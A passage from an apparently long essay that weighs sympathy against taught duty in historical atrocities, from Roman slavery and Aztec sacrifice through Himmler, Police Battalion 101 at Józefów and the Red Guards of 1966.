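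Tacitus describes one occasion when many Romans did feel such reluctance. In 61 CE a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of the city. An old custom required the execution of every slave living in his house, about 400 people, including women and children. A crowd gathered to save them, and some senators felt pity too. But Gaius Cassius, a distinguished lawyer, told the Senate that only fear could control households full of foreigners, and he won the vote. When the crowd threatened to stop the executions with stones and torches, Nero lined the road with soldiers.

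In this case the crowd, out of sympathy, opposed a killing that custom required, which is what Wentworth would expect. But Tacitus doesn't mention anyone who wanted to end slavery, and freed Roman slaves often bought slaves of their own. New moral teaching didn't end slavery either. Letters in the New Testament tell slaves to obey their masters, and most early bishops accepted slavery, although Gregory of Nyssa attacked it in the fourth century.

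### Exposed infants and the first orphanages

In 1 BCE a man called Hilarion, who was working in Alexandria, wrote home to a woman called Alis. He begged her to take care of their little one, promised to send money as soon as he was paid, and asked how she could think he would forget her. He also told her that if she had another baby, she should keep it if it was a boy and expose it if it was a girl.

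Exposing a baby meant leaving it outdoors, often on a rubbish heap or in a public place. Someone might take it home, usually to raise as a slave, so parents could hope it would live. Nobody knows how many babies Romans exposed. Donald Engels argued in 1980 that the population could not have survived the loss of a large share of its girls. Harris replied that exposure was widespread, and that parents' reasons included poverty, illness in the child, doubts about who the father was, and the wish to keep an inheritance together.

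There is fairly good evidence that teaching affected whether parents exposed newborns. Jews lived under the same empire, and many were just as poor, but their law forbade them to kill newborns. Tacitus included this in a hostile list of their customs. Christians adopted the prohibition. The Stoic philosopher Musonius Rufus also condemned exposure, especially by rich parents who did it to leave more to their older children. Hilarion's letter shows that a man could be tender towards one child and ready to abandon the next, so ordinary family affection did not reliably protect a newborn.

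The commenter's claim about orphanages is only partly right. Christians do seem to have founded the first institutions that housed orphans, from the fourth century onwards, and the one in Constantinople became famous. But most people before them did not dispose of orphans, and "disposed of" is a much better description of what happened to unwanted newborns. Relatives usually took orphans in, and Greek and Roman law provided guardians. Athens raised the sons of men killed in war at public expense. From about 100 CE, Roman emperors paid for the upkeep of some children in Italian towns, though most were boys and many had living parents.

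Christian parents also continued to abandon children. John Boswell's history *The Kindness of Strangers* (1988) traces the practice through the Middle Ages. The Foundling Hospital in London, whose founders meant well, took in almost 15,000 babies between 1756 and 1760 but couldn't keep so many alive, and only about 4,400 lived long enough to become apprentices.

### Aztec sacrifice

The Aztecs ruled much of central Mexico from their capital, Tenochtitlan, until the Spanish conquered it in 1521. In one of their stories, the gods created the present sun, but it would not move until the gods sacrificed themselves. The Aztecs therefore saw people as in debt to the gods, and one Aztec term for sacrifice means "debt payment". They believed that human hearts and blood helped keep the sun moving, and that the tears of children being taken to their deaths helped bring rain. Under the Great Temple,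 archaeologists found the remains of 42 children in a single offering to the rain god, which priests may have made during a drought in the 1450s.

Estimates of the number of victims vary enormously. The Spanish friar Diego Durán wrote that priests killed 80,400 people in four days in 1487, when the Aztecs rededicated the temple. That is about 14 people a minute, day and night, and few historians believe it. Another early source gives 20,000 for the same event. The historian Woodrow Borah once suggested 250,000 a year for the whole of central Mexico, which most specialists consider far too high. The conquistador Andrés de Tapia claimed that the great skull rack held 136,000 skulls. Archaeologists began to uncover the rack in 2015, and by 2020 they had found just over 600 skulls in a tower beside it, mostly of men but also of women and children. They have excavated only part of the site, so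 the true total is unknown. The finds rule out the suggestion that the Spanish invented the practice to excuse their conquest.

Sacrifice also served worldly purposes. Aztec rulers invited the leaders of rival cities to watch, and warriors rose in rank as they took more captives. A young warrior could want promotion, fear that the sun would fail and feel loyal to his city, and nobody could say which of these motives led him to take a prisoner.

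### Sacrifice and rank in the Pacific

Researchers can test whether human sacrifice helped rulers stay in power if they have enough societies to compare. *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (Watts et al., 2016) examines 93 traditional cultures with Austronesian languages, a family that spread from Taiwan across the Pacific and as far west as Madagascar. Forty of them had practised human sacrifice, according to Big Think's *Researchers Discover a New Reason Why Ancient Societies Practiced Human Sacrifice*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did human sacrifice create social stratification?* reports that 25% of the egalitarian societies practised it, compared with 37% of the moderately stratified ones and 67% of the highly stratified ones, where a person's rank was unlikely to change over a generation.

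These percentages don't show whether sacrifice or stratification came first. Two neighbouring islands might also share both practices only because the same ancestors settled them. The researchers therefore used a family tree of the languages to estimate when each culture had gained or lost sacrifice and social classes. They then compared models in which the two changed independently with models in which one affected the other. They found strong support for the idea that sacrifice made existing stratification more stable and helped turn it into a system of strictly inherited classes. The result doesn't explain how an equal society first became unequal.

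Watts gives an example of how human sacrifice could protect people of high rank. In Hawaii, someone who broke a major taboo could offer a slave's life in place of his own if he could afford a slave, so divine punishment, as Hawaiians understood it, was much milder for the rich.

In Quartz's *Was a modern, unjust society built on the bones of human sacrifice?*, Joseph Henrich, who led much of the fieldwork on fairness games, warns against inferring causation from the study and doubts that a tree of languages is a good guide to how people behaved. His second doubt seems reasonable, because people can copy a ritual from neighbours without learning their language. Scientific American also warned against generalizing too far from the study. A quarter of the egalitarian societies practised sacrifice, so it can't always have been a tool of the upper class.

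If Watts and colleagues are right, though, they have found an unusually clear case of what Wentworth suspected, a moral message that spread partly because it suited the people spreading it. The commenter could answer that the chiefs' wish to stay in power didn't come from the religion. Not all the motives in the older cases came from culture either. Roman poets may have taught boys to love glory, but soldiers hardly needed poems to want loot, and Aztec farmers didn't need priests to teach them to fear drought. Culture gave people ways to act on these motives. A grocer in modern Accra may want money as badly as a Roman slave dealer did, but the grocer doesn't sell people to get it.

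### Killing in societies without states

Assyria, Rome and Tenochtitlan all had armies, priests and kings. Small societies without these institutions also have cultures, so they can't show us human values without culture either. But if people in small societies rarely killed each other, that would suggest that states and their teaching were largely to blame for the cruelty of later ages.

*The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) calculated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species in 1,024 species of mammal. The average was about 0.3%. Related species tended to have similar rates, so the researchers used our position on the mammal family tree to predict a rate of 2% for humans. That is well above average because primates kill each other more than most mammals do and because humans are both social and territorial.

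They then compared this prediction with records from more than 600 human populations, going back to the Palaeolithic. Prehistoric bands and tribes were close to 2%. Chiefdoms were considerably more violent, and states were less violent than predicted. Bands and tribes of recent times were also well above 2%, perhaps because observers' accounts are a more complete record of deaths than bones are, or because these groups are more crowded or have had contact with colonial powers.

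The anthropologist Brian Ferguson welcomed most of this in a comment published in Horgan's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*. He thought the jump in chiefdoms, to what looked to him like 8% or 9%, supported his view that war grew with hierarchy. But he denied that the 2% showed an inherited urge to kill, since an ability to kill would produce the same figure. He also pointed out that the 2% included infanticide, executions and private murders as well as war. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026) make a related criticism in *Origins of violence*. In their data on 100 kinds of primate, including humans, infanticide occurred in 65% and the killing of adults from other groups in only 22%. The kinds with more everyday squabbling were no more likely to kill, which fits Wrangham's view that aggression is not a single trait.

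Archaeologists have argued for longer about whether 2% is close to the true figure. Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), listed 21 prehistoric sites at which war caused 15% of deaths on average. Gat (2015) cites violent death rates of up to 25% for adult men. Ferguson (2013), in *Pinker's List*, objects that the list favours violent places. One of the sites had no violent deaths, six others were poor evidence of war, and the rest were far from typical. The most famous is Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan that is more than 10,000 years old, where 24 of 59 skeletons lay with pieces of stone that the excavators took for weapons. Some of these were ordinary chips of stone, and one specialist counted only four violent deaths among 41 fairly complete skeletons. That count now looks too low, since Basava cites later work that found repeated violence there against men, women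 and children. In a similar cemetery across the Nile, however, only one of 39 people seems to have died violently.

Skeletons also leave out many violent deaths, because only one projectile wound in three or four marks the bone, according to Scientific American's *War Is Not Part of Human Nature*. If 2% of the skeletons in a cemetery had marks from fatal projectile wounds, projectiles might have killed 6% to 8% of the people. Gómez and colleagues found no such undercount in periods for which they had both skeletons and written statistics, but those periods are much later than the ones in dispute.

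Pinker replied in *Steve Pinker on John Horgan's view of war* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016) that his opponents had retreated from denying that early people killed each other to denying that the killing was war. The label matters somewhat, because a raid on another camp is evidence of how people treat outsiders, while a man killing his rival in a rage is evidence of how people act when angry. Contact with colonial states can't explain all the violence. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* reports that about a quarter of the skeletons of people who fished and hunted on that South American coast between about 10,000 and 4,000 years ago show injuries that other people probably caused.

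Our World in Data's *Data review* concludes that rates of violence differed widely between societies without states but were on average much higher than in modern states. *The Origins of War* (Meijer, 2024) likewise finds that relations between early groups ranged from cooperation to conflict, depending on the time and region. This variation suggests that human nature allows for both peaceful and very violent ways of life, whereas a low average would have supported Wentworth and uniformly high rates would have supported his critic.

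Lower death rates don't necessarily mean kinder attitudes. Basava compared how 73 societies treated enemies in war and found little or no link between a society's size or centralization and how indiscriminately it killed. Some small societies had strict rules. The Mae Enga of Papua New Guinea spared women, children and the wounded in wars between clans, which also exchanged goods and paid each other compensation. Europeans developed rules to protect civilians, but generally thought these did not apply to the "uncivilized" peoples in their colonies.

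### False beliefs and indifference to outsiders

A person can support a cruel practice because he is wrong about the facts, or because he cares little about the victims. Suppose an Aztec priest cares as much about a captive as about anyone else, but thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the sun will fail without this sacrifice. Tenochtitlan had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants. By his reckoning, sparing the captive would lead to 200 deaths on average, compared with one if he is sacrificed. Sympathy won't stop this priest, and the more he cares about the city's children, the more determined he will be to perform the sacrifice.

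Many Aztecs seem to have believed they owed the gods a debt, since priests and nobles regularly cut their own ears and tongues to offer blood. But that belief alone doesn't explain why most of the people they sacrificed were captives or slaves. A priest who valued everyone equally might have drawn lots among the whole population, nobles included. So sacrifice seems to have rested both on a false belief about the sun and on the low value that people put on outsiders and slaves.

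Caesar's conquests depended much less on any mistake of fact. He knew that the people he attacked would suffer, but he gave their good little weight, so his *w* for them in the prisoner's dilemma was close to zero. Parents could expose an infant because they were poor, or because they cared less about a girl than about a boy, without holding any strange theory of the world. Slavery is a mixed case. Aristotle's belief that some people were natural slaves was false, but it was also very convenient for slave-owners. Romans continued to buy slaves even after Florentinus and his colleagues gave up that belief.

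These differences affect what correcting a false belief could achieve, leaving aside the harder question of whether better information would change a believer's values. An Aztec who learned how the sun works would lose his main reason for the sacrifices. The priests would then stop killing captives, but the warriors who had caught them could still sell them as slaves.

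## Huckleberry Finn and Himmler: sympathy against taught duty

An Aztec priest who believed the sun would fail without human sacrifice could kill out of concern for his city. Other people feel sorry for their victim but go ahead because they believe duty requires it. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974) compared three people with bad moral principles: Huckleberry Finn, the SS leader Heinrich Himmler and the American theologian Jonathan Edwards. He asked how sympathy affects people who hold such principles, and what the rest of us should learn from them, since we can't be sure our own principles are good.

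### Bennett's three consciences

Bennett grants that a person with appalling principles can still have a morality, by which he means a set of principles that someone sincerely accepts as the standard for acting well. He calls a morality bad if he deeply disapproves of its principles, but he doesn't claim he can prove that his own are better. By sympathy he means any kind of fellow-feeling, including pity and reluctance to hurt someone. Sympathy is a feeling, not a judgement about what one ought to do, so it can conflict with principles, even good ones. For example, a mother may have to hand her screaming child to a doctor when she would much rather hold on to him.

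If the principles are bad, an act that a person regards as weak may be right. Bennett's example comes from chapter 16 of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they get close to a free state, Huck's conscience torments him. He thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. Then Jim says that he will buy his wife and children out of slavery, or steal them if he has to. Huck is shocked and sets off in a canoe to report him. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he ever had, and the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Huck feels sick. When two men hunting runaway slaves ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he tries to tell the truth, finds that he can't, and says the man is white.

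Bennett points out that all the reasons Huck can state are reasons to give Jim up. Huck never tells himself that friendship matters too, or that nobody can own a person. He just can't give Jim up, and he concludes that he is weak and wicked.

Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS and its concentration camps, acted on his principles. He told his generals that it had been hard to face hundreds of corpses and remain decent. When his physician, Felix Kersten, objected to the plan to destroy the Jews, Himmler replied, by Kersten's account, that they would suffer greatly and that it would be a heavy burden for him. Himmler had nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten attributed to this inner conflict. Bennett concludes that Himmler felt sympathy for his victims and overrode it.

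Jonathan Edwards, a preacher in eighteenth-century New England, seems to have felt no conflict. He argued that any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad, so eternal torment is the right punishment. He also said that the saved will rejoice when they see the damned suffer, because it would not be fitting to love people whom God doesn't love. Bennett thinks Edwards's morality was worse than Himmler's and suspects that ordinary sympathy played little part in his life. That suspicion goes a little beyond the evidence, since a preacher may describe hell vividly because he pities his listeners and hopes fear will keep them from going there.

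Back on the raft, Huck realizes he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest. Bennett expects this to turn out well for Huck, whose sympathies are kind and whose principles are cruel. But most people have spells of anger, meanness or depression when they feel little for anyone, and a principle can help them act well at those times. Huck's mistake was to think he had to accept the morality of Missouri whole or have none. He could have revised it, as Wilfred Owen revised his. Owen entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, but he later wrote a poem in which a man who is too slow with his gas mask chokes to death, and he called it a lie that dying for one's country is sweet and fitting.

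Bennett therefore thinks that sympathy and principle should correct each other. People can't coherently say that the principles they now accept are bad, but they can expect that some could be improved, just as they can expect that some of their beliefs are false. So they should keep testing their principles against their sympathies. But Bennett doesn't think they should always follow sympathy. He thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that a soldier horrified by particular incidents should not have become a pacifist because of them. He gives no rule for deciding whether to follow sympathy or principle in a new case, and it's hard to see how he could, since a person would already have to trust one to use it to test the other.

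### What Missouri taught

Twain set the novel where and when he grew up, in Missouri in the 1830s and 1840s. In his autobiography he recalled that he had no aversion to slavery as a schoolboy, because nobody he knew criticized it and the local ministers taught that God approved of it. In notes for an 1895 lecture tour, he described Huck's crisis as a collision between "a sound heart and a deformed conscience".

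Roman lawyers called slavery contrary to nature but accepted it. In the American South, many of slavery's defenders came to teach that it was right. John C. Calhoun told the Senate in 1837 that slavery was "a positive good", and ministers defended it from the Bible. Edwards had owned slaves. In 1845 Southern Baptists formed a separate convention, largely because Northern Baptists would not appoint slave-owners as missionaries.

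Clarke (2020) shows in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that other views competed with this teaching. Missouri bordered the free state of Illinois, and abolitionists crossed the river to hand out pamphlets and help people escape. Mobs sometimes lynched these abolitionists. Propaganda for slavery described them as fools, or as frauds who lured slaves away to exploit them. White Missourians also disagreed about how owners should treat slaves. Some objected to separating families, or to selling people down the river to plantations where the work was harder. Huck disapproves of separating families and is afraid people will call him an abolitionist. So Clarke rejects Bennett's claim that Huck can't conceive of any other morality.

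Huck Finn's Missouri is poor evidence for the view of Wentworth's critic that slavery shows what people are like without moral teaching. Slave-owners would have wanted unpaid labour without a church's encouragement, but it took sermons and laws to make Huck, who owned nobody, feel like a thief for helping his friend Jim.

Opponents of slavery relied on culture too. Quakers and evangelical Christians had spent decades teaching that slavery was a sin, and Harriet Beecher Stowe, a minister's daughter, wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) to make readers feel it. In one chapter, an Ohio senator has just voted for a law against helping runaways when a young mother who has escaped comes to his house. Until then, he has thought of fugitives only as a word in a newspaper, but after meeting her he drives her to safety that night. Stowe hoped that a novel could have a similar effect on readers who would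 never meet a fugitive.

### Where Huck's sympathy came from

Rousseau thought pity was older than society. If so, pity might correct what a society teaches. But Huck's feeling for Jim grew during their journey, and philosophers disagree about what kind of feeling it was.

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) says that Bennett makes Huck merely soft-hearted. She argues that people deserve moral praise for a right act if they do it for the reasons that make it right, even if they don't know that those reasons make it right. She imagines an extremist, Ron, who wants to kill a woman, Tamara, but thinks it is wrong to kill a fellow Jew. He spares her because he wants to do the right thing. He deserves no praise, because killing Tamara would be wrong for a reason that has nothing to do with her being Jewish.

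Huck is the reverse of Ron. He talks with Jim day after day, and Jim shares his language, superstitions and ignorance. Huck never thinks about what this implies, but he increasingly treats Jim as a person like himself, and once surprises himself by apologizing to him. Arpaly contrasts him with people who hold liberal views but cross the road when they see someone of another race. Huck's reactions are better than his racist opinions. Arpaly would give him no credit if he had helped Jim out of a kind of reflex, like people's fondness for animals with big eyes.

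Philosophers still disagree about whether Huck deserves praise. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends him against James Montmarquet, who thought Huck couldn't deserve praise unless he believed he ought to help Jim. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) makes a case for moral incapacity, roughly the idea that there are things a person cannot bring himself to do. Whether Huck would act well again matters more to someone deciding how far to rely on sympathy. Arpaly's reading suggests that he would, because a boy who has noticed that Jim is a person should continue to treat him as one.

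Clarke tests both readings against the rest of the novel. Near the end, slave hunters lock Jim in a cabin, and Huck asks his friend Tom Sawyer to help free him. Freeing him would be easy, but Tom wants an escape like the ones in adventure stories. The boys keep Jim there for three weeks, fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, which nearly breaks his teeth. Huck reports that the trick couldn't have worked better. Even in chapter 16, he feels nothing for Jim's wife and children and is sorry for the stranger who owns them. When Jim later gives up his chance of freedom to stay with Tom, who has been shot, Huck decides that Jim must be "white inside". This makes Jim an exception and leaves the rule unchanged for everyone else. Clarke concludes that a bad morality can shape the sympathies that are supposed to correct it, and that people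 also have to think consciously about their moral assumptions.

A novel can't settle a question about human nature, and many readers think Twain simply wrote a bad ending, though Clarke reads it as an allegory of how Americans treated black people in the twenty years after the Civil War. But real people do make exceptions like Huck's. Clarke mentions apartheid South Africa, whose government treated some foreigners as honorary whites.

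On the inborn reading, then, Huck's sympathy wasn't an unprocessed value. It came partly from what he saw of Jim, which isn't moral teaching, but also from Jim's thanks and praise just when Huck was about to betray him. On the felt reading, both his guilt and his affection are his own, and the affection happens to be stronger. The endorsed reading gives the worst result, that Huck should hand Jim over, because he has thought about the rule against stealing slaves and accepts it, while he regards his affection as a weakness. He would probably need to learn more, and reflect much better than he does, before his considered values agreed with his feelings.

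### Himmler at Posen

On 4 October 1943, Himmler spoke to about ninety senior SS officers in Posen (now Poznań), in occupied Poland. In the passage on exterminating the Jews, reproduced in Yad Vashem's *From a Speech by Himmler before Senior SS Officers in Poznan*, he complained that every German approved of the policy and then wanted to spare "his one decent Jew". He was mocking the kind of exception that Huck makes for Jim. None of these people had watched the killing, Himmler said, whereas most of his listeners knew what hundreds of corpses looked like. He told the officers that they had stayed decent, apart from cases of human weakness, and that the experience had made them hard. He claimed they had a moral right and a duty to kill, but no right to keep so much as a watch or a cigarette, and said that SS men who had stolen from the dead would die for it.

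Bennett takes "decent" to mean that the killers could still feel pity. The speech supports him only in part. In German History in Documents and Images' *Excerpt from Himmler's Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen*, Himmler says that an SS man must be honest, decent and loyal to people of his own blood and to nobody else. He mentions shuddering only once, when he recalls how the SS shot fellow Nazis in a purge in 1934. So by decency he may have meant discipline and honesty among Germans more than pity for Jews. But he would hardly have praised his officers for enduring the killing if he had thought they found it easy. Kersten's testimony is better evidence of pity than the speech, although historians have found parts of his memoirs unreliable.

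He also told them how to answer pity. If a man says that it is inhuman to make women and children dig an anti-tank ditch because the work will kill them, Himmler replies that the man is murdering his own people, because without the ditch German soldiers, the sons of German mothers, will die. This argument has the same form as Bennett's advice to the Allied soldier not to let his horror at particular incidents turn him against the war. Himmler's version is monstrous because he gave no weight to the people digging the ditch. Checking one's pity against one's principles leads to disaster when the principles already exclude the people one pities. Himmler's defence of the extermination also rested on a falsehood, that the Jews wanted to destroy Germany.

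Himmler also appealed to his officers' feelings. He invoked fear when he said that Jews in German cities would be secret saboteurs, and disgust when he compared them to a bacillus. He claimed that the SS had killed out of love for its people. Two days later, he told a meeting of party leaders that Jewish children had to die too, because they would otherwise grow up and take revenge on "our sons and grandsons" (*Himmler Speech*, quoting Matthias Schmidt's book on Albert Speer). He was appealing to parents' fear for their children, which is about as natural a feeling as anyone has.

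Hannah Arendt thought that the SS had found a way to use pity. In a passage of *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), reproduced in the quotation collection WIST, she says that the problem was less the killers' consciences than the "animal pity" that normal people feel when they see physical suffering. Himmler's trick was to turn this pity towards the self, so that a killer could think about the horrible things he had to watch and how heavily his duty weighed on him, instead of what he had done to people. There are good reasons to doubt Arendt's portrait of Adolf Eichmann as a thoughtless official. The Conversation's *Is it time to reconsider the idea of the banality of evil* notes that prosecutors at his 1961 trial showed that he had defied Himmler in late 1944 by ordering death marches of Hungarian Jews. But her point about pity doesn't depend on Eichmann, and it can be checked against the record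 of one police battalion.

### The offer at Józefów

Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men, most of them from Hamburg. They included dockers, truck drivers, salesmen and clerks. Their average age was 39, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. In *One Day in Jozefow*, the historian Christopher Browning (1991) reconstructed what they did from the interrogations of 210 of them in the 1960s and 1970s. The men had all grown up before the Nazis took power, and many came from a part of German society that had opposed the Nazis.

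On 13 July 1942, the battalion arrived at the Polish village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. It had orders to send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, explained this to his men with tears in his eyes. He said that he didn't like the orders either, and that it might help to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. One man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp silenced the captain, and ten or twelve others then stepped forward too.

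The rest rounded up the villagers. In the forest, each policeman walked beside the person he was going to shoot. Some asked for other work after a few killings, and some missed on purpose or stayed near the trucks, trying to look busy. One asked to stop after he learned that his second victim was a German mother from Kassel, there with her daughter. Another ran into the woods and vomited. Most carried on until dusk, by which time they had killed about 1,500 people.

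In *Ordinary Men* (1992), whose concluding chapter The Montréal Review reprinted in 2024, Browning estimates that at least 10% of the battalion and certainly no more than 20%, or between 50 and 100 men, did not become killers. Refusing carried little risk. He reports that in 45 years of trials, no defendant had documented a case of dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Some refusers in the battalion got extra guard duty or missed a promotion. A lieutenant who refused from the beginning went home to Hamburg that November and later rose in rank.

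Almost all the men were horrified at first, so this looks like Bennett's conflict, with sympathy losing in most cases. But much of their distress fits Arendt's description. After Józefów, the battalion mostly forced people onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka, while auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps did the worst of the violence. Decades later, the policemen still spoke of the forest with horror, but they said that at the trains they had only stood in the cordon. If they had mainly been distressed for the victims, the trains should have troubled them nearly as much. Some men took babies to the assembly point to avoid shooting them on the spot, though this did not save the babies. Trapp wept like a child during the massacre and still had his men carry it out.

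Most of the refusers also sounded much like Huck, telling their comrades that they were too weak to shoot. Huck meant it when he said he wasn't man enough to give Jim up, but Browning thinks the policemen were partly being tactful, since a man who said he was too good to kill would have been accusing his friends. Two of them later explained that they had businesses at home and didn't need a police career. One was the lieutenant, who alone added that he had known many Jews through his work, which Arpaly would expect to matter. But even he once led his men to a killing site, when Trapp wasn't there to protect him.

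### Why the others shot

Browning gives most weight to conformity. A man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and risked their contempt in a hostile country where he had nobody else to talk to. Several men said they had not wanted to look like cowards. They too were following a feeling, the wish for approval, which is as good a candidate for an innate drive as pity is. At Józefów it worked against pity.

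Edith Kurzweil noted that the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion's records and came to a different conclusion. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Why Did 'Ordinary' Germans Kill Jews?*, Goldhagen argues in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the policemen killed because they believed, like most Germans of the time, that exterminating the Jews was just. If he is right, the men felt little conflict between sympathy and duty and were closer to Edwards than to Himmler as Bennett describes him.

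Most historians rejected Goldhagen's book. The men's bitterness and heavy drinking after Józefów are evidence against him, but weaker evidence than they seem, because a man can be sick at the sight of blood and still believe in the cause. The men's testimony can't settle whether they believed in it either. The interrogators hardly asked about antisemitism, and a policeman who admitted to racial hatred would have made it easier for a German court to convict him of murder. Browning himself says it is still unclear what their silence about antisemitism means.

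Claudia Koonz, a historian of Nazi Germany, argues in *The Nazi Conscience* (2003) that Nazism had its own ethics, which required Germans to put the community before themselves and defined who belonged to it. She focuses particularly on the teachers, scholars and officials who presented racism in a respectable tone, which many Germans found more persuasive than crude abuse. The Posen speech fits her account well. Himmler thought that stealing a cigarette deserved death and that mass murder deserved praise, so he had a strict morality, but it excluded most of humanity.

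One pamphlet in the police training material that Browning found warned against Christianity, liberalism and Marxism because all three taught that human beings are equal. It ended by telling readers to have more children. None of the surviving material prepared policemen to kill Jewish women and children, and the most thorough pamphlet came out in 1943, after this battalion had done most of its killing. So the teaching probably lowered the value the men placed on Jewish lives without making them want to kill. Fairly light pressure, such as an order or the thought of their friends' contempt, was then enough to make them do it.

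This is strong evidence against trusting whatever one's culture teaches. Wentworth's critic could answer that these men had also learned as boys that murder was wrong, and that 1,500 people would have lived if they had followed that teaching. That is true, but it only helps someone who can tell which of the two teachings to follow. Pity would have been a better guide that morning than the orders, but it was too weak to stop most of the men who felt it.

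### Distance and numbers

Sympathy weakens when the victim is out of sight. Browning compares Józefów with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to another volunteer, who was actually an actor. When they could hear the man's complaints and cries, two thirds obeyed the experimenter to the end. When they could also see him, 40% did, and when they had to push his hand onto the shock plate, 30% did. When somebody else gave the shocks and they only helped, almost everyone obeyed. Similarly, more of the policemen dropped out in the forest than at the railway stations.

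The psychologist Paul Bloom, who co-wrote the first study of infants watching helpers and hinderers, made a broader case in *Against Empathy* (2016), where empathy means feeling what someone else feels. He compares it to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark, and he thinks people point it at those who are near, attractive or like themselves. He cites an experiment in which Daniel Batson and colleagues told volunteers about a sick girl on a waiting list for treatment. Most of those who had tried to imagine her feelings moved her ahead of children who needed it more, while most of those who had tried to stay objective did not. Bloom also argues that empathy for victims on one's own side can make people crueller to the other side. Trapp appealed to that empathy when he mentioned the bombs falling on Germany, and so did Himmler when he mentioned German mothers.

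Clarke uses Bloom's work against Bennett, but Bloom and Bennett are discussing slightly different things. Bloom approves of compassion, by which he means caring about people without sharing their pain. Bennett's sympathy includes that kind of concern, along with a reluctance to do harm.

There is also evidence that people have some control over the limits Bloom describes. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne reported in 2011 that volunteers felt less for eight suffering children than for one, but only if they expected to be asked for money. They seem to have suppressed their feelings because they expected that helping would cost them money. If so, people could also decide to let themselves feel more. This is a fair reply to Bloom, but it isn't very reassuring about Józefów, where every man in the line had a reason to feel as little as possible.

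Others at the time did save Jews, and taught duty played a large part in that too. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed about 400 rescuers about their motives. By their classification, somewhat more than a third acted mainly out of empathy and about a tenth out of principles they had reached for themselves. About half acted because a group they respected expected it of them, often after a priest or a member of a resistance network had asked. The rescuers may have misremembered their motives after some forty years. But if even a large minority remembered correctly, the readiness to do what one's group expects, which kept most of Trapp's men in line, also led people to rescue Jews.

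## The Red Guards: wanting approval and learning what earns it

Many of the policemen at Józefów shot partly to keep their comrades' respect, and the killing sickened most of them. In Beijing in the summer of 1966, teenagers beat teachers to death, and some of them were proud of it. They had learned from Mao Zedong and from each other what to be proud of, but they hadn't needed to learn to want admiration. It is very hard to say how much of their violence came from wanting admiration and how much from what they had been taught.

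### The death of Bian Zhongyun

Bian Zhongyun was a fifty-year-old vice-principal of a girls' secondary school attached to Beijing Normal University. It was one of the best schools in the city, and many of the girls were daughters of senior officials. On the afternoon of 5 August 1966, some of them rounded up Bian and four other administrators, poured ink on them, made them carry heavy loads of earth, and beat them with table legs and with sticks that had nails in them. After two or three hours Bian lost consciousness. The students left her on a rubbish cart, and she was dead by the time she reached the hospital across the road. Wang Youqin, a pupil at the school who later became a historian of the period, concluded that Bian was the first teacher in Beijing to die this way.

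After a tremor that spring, someone asked Bian whether pupils should rescue Mao's portrait from the classroom in an earthquake. She only told them to get outside quickly, and this became one of the accusations against her.

On 18 August, Mao greeted about a million young people in Tiananmen Square. Song Binbin, a student leader at Bian's school, pinned a Red Guard armband on his sleeve. He asked her name. "Binbin" suggests gentleness and refinement, and he told her she should be martial. Newspapers spread the story across the country. (Song always denied taking part in the beating, and in 2014 she apologized for failing to protect the teachers.) By an official count, Red Guards killed 1,772 people in Beijing that August and September.

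Mao's circle did little to discourage them. ChinaFile's *How Reds Smashed Reds*, a review of a book by the Stanford sociologist Andrew Walder, reports that Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, told a group of Red Guards that "beating people is no big deal". A few weeks later Mao said he didn't think Beijing was all that chaotic. The killing in the city got worse after the rally, as one would expect if the students wanted Mao's approval. But they had also just learned that nobody would punish them, so we can't tell from the timing whether the approval or the lack of punishment mattered more.

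### How students gained standing

The early Red Guards cared a lot about parentage. They recruited the children of workers, poor peasants, soldiers, officials and revolutionary martyrs, and one of their slogans was that a hero's son was a good man and a reactionary's son a bastard. Members wore their parents' old army uniforms. They could raise their standing further by quoting Mao, raiding the homes of suspected class enemies and showing no pity.

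Students had already been competing over political virtue for years. The political scientist Susan Shirk interviewed people who had left Chinese schools for Hong Kong, and in *Competitive Comrades* (1982) she describes a system in which university places and good jobs depended partly on devotion to the cause. Schools couldn't test devotion with an exam, so pupils showed it by leading meetings, volunteering for manual work and criticizing their classmates, who often suspected them of faking.

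The standard had not always required cruelty. In 1963 the party told everyone to imitate Lei Feng, a dead soldier famous for kind deeds and for his love of Mao. Jung Chang, then a schoolgirl in Chengdu, recalls in *Wild Swans* (1991) that she and her classmates went to the railway station to carry old women's luggage. Some of the women took them for thieves, so the children had to pull the bundles away from them. By the end of 1966 Chang was a Red Guard. The violence horrified her, but she blamed herself for any instinct that went against Mao's instructions, much as Huck Finn blamed himself for being unable to betray Jim.

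The standard soon changed again. Walder (2017), in *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966-1969*, describes how the Red Guards split into factions. The "rebel" faction attacked local officials, and it grew after Mao openly backed it in October 1966. Having an official for a father, an advantage in August, was now often a danger. Within about two years the party had purged Song Binbin's father too.

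### Who killed most of the victims

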